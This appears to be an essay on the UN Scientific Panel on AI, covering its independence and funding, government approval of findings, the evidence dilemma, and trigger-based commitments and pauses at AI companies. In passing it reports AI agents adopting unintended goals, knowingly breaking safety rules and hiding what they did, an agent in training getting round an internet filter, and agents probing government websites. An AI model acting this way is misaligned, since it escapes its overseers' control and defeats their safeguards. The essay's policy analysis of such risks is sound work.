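Critics attacked the panel's independence more than its findings. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy founded with a technology fortune. Tucker and colleagues say this funding is a reason for disclosure, not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so she was not opposed to having one.

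Some members and donors have interests in AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* notes that one member is a senior director at Google DeepMind and another a principal scientist at Microsoft. According to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

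In its defence, the panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover shareholdings or salaries. The panel needs knowledge that a ban on people from industry would exclude, just as the ozone treaty's technology panel needs engineers who know the factories. Publishing members' declarations of interests would do it very little harm. Here the European Medicines Agency is a better model than the IPCC. The agency lists its experts' interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

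The panel depended on donors from the start. The resolution asked Guterres to support it "within existing resources", and at his press conference a reporter pointed out that the UN had none to spare. Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found. Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund, so that no donor's money can be matched to a particular report. This protects independence but doesn't guarantee enough money; the IPCC has such a fund and may still run out in 2028.

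Another complaint is that the panel played down disagreement. Its mandate is to document scientific disputes as well as consensus, yet it reported only "a broad consensus" that did not commit any member to every point. This criticism is partly right, because the panel showed where studies conflict, as on jobs, but not where its members did. Readers can't tell whether all 40 members supported a sentence or only 25. The panel also doesn't use the IPCC's fixed terms for probability. Tucker and colleagues also object that it relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including for how fast time horizons double. That figure comes from METR, which accepts computing credits from the companies but no cash, so it is a weaker example than they suggest.

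Two other critics doubt that the panel's work can be purely scientific. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel warns about a few firms' power while recommending a rapid spread of AI that would depend on those firms' investment. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it and set its goals. Both critics object to the panel's framing, which scientists can't settle by a vote. If panel members disagreed more openly, readers would at least see that there were choices to make.

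### Should governments approve the text?

Governments that have argued over every line of a summary find it hard to disown the result. In 1995 Saudi Arabia resisted any statement about human influence on climate, but it consented to the sentence that the meeting adopted. For AI, the consent of the United States and China would matter most, because companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Neither government would have to accept an awkward finding in an independent report. Getting their consent is the main reason to copy the IPCC fully, including the line-by-line government approval that Suleyman and Schmidt left out.

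IPCC approval meetings last days, while drafting and review take years, so government approval need not make an AI panel slow. The panel could write quickly and ask governments to approve only a page or two each year. The greater danger is that governments that control procedure can use it to stall, as the disputes over the IPCC's timetable and the chemicals panel's rules show. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the resolution left the UN panel's rules of procedure open, whereas member states set them for the IPCC. Scientists therefore have a chance to write rules that make obstruction harder.

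People who don't want governments to approve such reports can cite the UN panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel released it in September, as world leaders gathered in New York, 26 days after the detailed accounts of the break-in appeared. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. If the brief had needed government approval, a government with a leading AI company to protect might have spent a week trying to soften that sentence. However, governments can also ignore a finding they never approved.

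Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, describe the problem as balancing rigour and legitimacy. The Carnegie Endowment report *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single body could do both well. It proposed a broad, inclusive process at the UN alongside a narrower scientific report on advanced AI, which is roughly what now exists. Tech Policy Press's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* calls for linking these efforts with the national institutes that test models.

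Several bodies can catch one another's mistakes, as satellites and ocean floats did for sea level, but only if they work independently. Bengio leads both the UN panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN report cites the other for several of its main warnings, and both use METR's figures. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a float. A second chair with a different view of the risks would make having two reports more useful.

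The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, opposes creating any panel, because an official body would entrench one view of AI. The history of lead gives this argument some support. For decades the recognised experts on lead were Robert Kehoe and his colleagues, and an official panel in 1960 would probably have endorsed his belief that lead in the body was natural. Clair Patterson, who challenged that belief, would then have had to argue against the United Nations as well as the industry. AI is a young field whose experts disagree widely, so an early consensus could easily be wrong.

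But Patterson would not have fared much better without a panel. Kehoe's view prevailed because his laboratory had the money and the data, and AI companies have a similar advantage. A panel that publishes dissenting opinions and revises its findings every year seems less likely to entrench an error than leaving the subject to whoever holds the evidence. The Institute's argument is best read as a case against forced consensus.

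Support for the UN panel could fade. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres, its main champion, is stepping down. His successor will inherit a panel that the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, voted against.

### How slow a risk is AI?

The case for any such panel depends on having time to assess the evidence and act on it. AI is only partly a slow risk, if that means a risk whose causes people can measure years before its worst effects. Some of the harms the UN panel lists build up gradually, such as the loss of trust in information, the concentration of economic power and the neglect of small languages. A large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would be sudden, but the ability that made it possible would have grown over time, and people could have measured that growth, if only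 roughly.

There is much less time to respond to AI risks than to climate change. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for hacking in February 2026 and first classed one as "Critical", its top level, seven months later, in September. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024.

Suppose AI systems become dangerous in some respect once their time horizon is ten times what it is now. That would take about 13 months if horizons double every four months, and about 23 if they double every seven. A law that takes 40 months would come too late in either case. Nobody knows at what time horizon such a danger would appear, and a time horizon is only a rough guide to danger. But the example shows that whether a risk is slow or fast depends on how long the response takes. The ozone hole deepened within a few years, and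 governments still signed a treaty 28 months after they learned of it.

AI also differs from pollution in how easily people can undo a mistake. A CFC molecule stays in the air for decades, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. Tucker and colleagues recount that an American export-control directive made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide in June 2026, and that officials reversed the directive after 18 days. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Governments therefore have more room to wait and correct errors with hosted models than with models that anyone can download.

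### Evidence, interests and substitutes

Foresight may also never have been the main obstacle. Cheap fuel and economic change probably did most to cut sulphur emissions, CFC makers accepted limits once they could sell substitutes, and carbon dioxide emissions kept rising after 1990 despite clear warnings. On this view, even if a scientific panel for AI produced excellent reports, the companies' interests would decide what happened.

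The Hugging Face break-in supports this view. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of the three conditions that came together there: a goal the AI's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The UN panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which more foresight would not have fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic are also closer to the position of an oil company than to that of DuPont, because AI models are their main business, while CFCs were a small part of DuPont's.

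In AI, the closest equivalent to a substitute chemical is a safeguard that lets a company keep selling its product, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. Companies will adopt such safeguards more readily than limits on what their models can do. If good safeguards turn out to be cheap, AI may be brought under control as CFCs were, but otherwise progress may be as slow as it has been with coal. Research on safeguards may therefore do more to reduce the risks than another report describing them.

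But interests better explain how fast governments acted than what they acted on. Without measurements, nobody would have known that sulphur crossed borders or that the ozone hole came from chlorine, so nobody would have had a reason to switch to cheap substitutes. Knowledge about AI is also at an earlier stage than knowledge about climate was in 1990, when scientists could already use physics to predict what more carbon dioxide would do. The UN panel can't yet say how much AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, and on questions like this, lack of evidence is still an obstacle.

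### Acting before the evidence is in

The first *International AI Safety Report* coined the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and perhaps acting too late. The UN panel adopted the term and called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose there is a probability p that a technology will do damage L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. A government can pay C now. Or it can wait for conclusive evidence, which arrives too late with probability q. Waiting then costs on average

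p × [q × L + (1 − q) × C]

As an invented example, if p is 10%, L is €20 billion, C is €1 billion and q is 40%, waiting costs €860 million on average, compared with €1 billion for acting at once. If q rises above about 47%, acting at once is cheaper. If a reporting rule that costs €100 million would bring the evidence sooner and cut q to 20%, the average cost of waiting would fall to €480 million. Including the rule, the total would be €580 million, which is less than the cost of either acting at once or waiting without the rule. A government therefore need not choose only between a costly restriction and doing nothing.

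Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence depends on who does the research and what companies disclose. The tobacco industry demanded more evidence for decades while it worked to maintain doubt. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States all still have much to do.

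In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend basing AI rules on evidence. Rules based on speculation can target the wrong danger, burden useful products and stay in force long after they are known to be mistaken. A limit on training compute, for example, may miss a small model that better methods have made dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues still want governments to act rather than wait, by encouraging testing before release, monitoring harm afterwards, requiring more openness about safety practices and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

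The two camps recommend much the same first steps. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime to a product whose danger nobody can yet confirm or rule out, and so about who bears the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument where companies hold the evidence, because a company can then benefit from withholding it. Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger argument on costly restrictions on uses whose harm would be visible and reversible. Demanding evidence is reasonable from people who also support the rules needed to collect it, but otherwise it amounts to a request for delay.

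### Commitments with a trigger

One way to soften the dilemma is to agree in advance which evidence will trigger which action. Holden Karnofsky called these agreements if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards reliably prevent this. Such a promise needs a threshold, a test for whether a model has crossed it, and an action. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arise can still agree on what to do if it does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds.

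The warning level has to be below the danger level, because tests happen at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 64 hours, horizons double every four months, the company tests every two months and safeguards take six months to prepare. Up to eight months, or two doublings, could pass after a model crosses the warning level before the safeguards are ready. The warning level must therefore be no higher than 16 hours. If horizons began to double every three months, it would have to drop to about ten hours.

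Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023, pledging to pause development if its safeguards did not keep pace with its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful developers may build the same dangerous systems.

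However, the exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company would lose most by pausing and is most tempted to cut corners. DuPont had also promised to stop making CFCs if somebody proved they were harmful, but it stopped only after an international treaty had begun to bind its rivals as well. Anthropic's retreat is therefore good evidence that a company can't be relied on to keep a promise that hurts its business when its rivals aren't bound by it, but much weaker evidence that triggers would fail if they applied to everyone.

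On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. Two days later it began to release the model, giving only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. A threshold set in advance did lead to action. But OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also chose the threshold, ran the process and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The UN panel found that companies generally work this way, with no standard evaluation or outside check.

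Most of the other pauses followed accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, although its policy now required less of it than before. These pauses show that leading companies can stop important work for weeks, which many people had thought unrealistic. They also show that an incident can make a company act faster than a forecast or a panel's report can.

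OpenAI's September pause was the broadest and the hardest to assess. The company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operate tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got round an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but didn't say what evidence would make it confident. A trigger commitment should state the conditions for ending a pause as well as for starting one, so that outsiders can tell whether the company resumed because it had solved the problem or because it no longer wanted to wait.

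Thresholds also have to be measurable. METR investigated whether Anthropic had crossed one of its thresholds and could not determine the answer. A commitment should state what happens when the result is unclear. OpenAI set a reasonable example with Astra in August, when it acted because it could not rule out the higher level.

Governments have begun to discuss thresholds that would apply to every company. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared on 21 September that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The UN panel could advise on where to set the thresholds. The institution would need access to a model before release to check whether it had crossed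 one, and companies still choose whether to grant that access.
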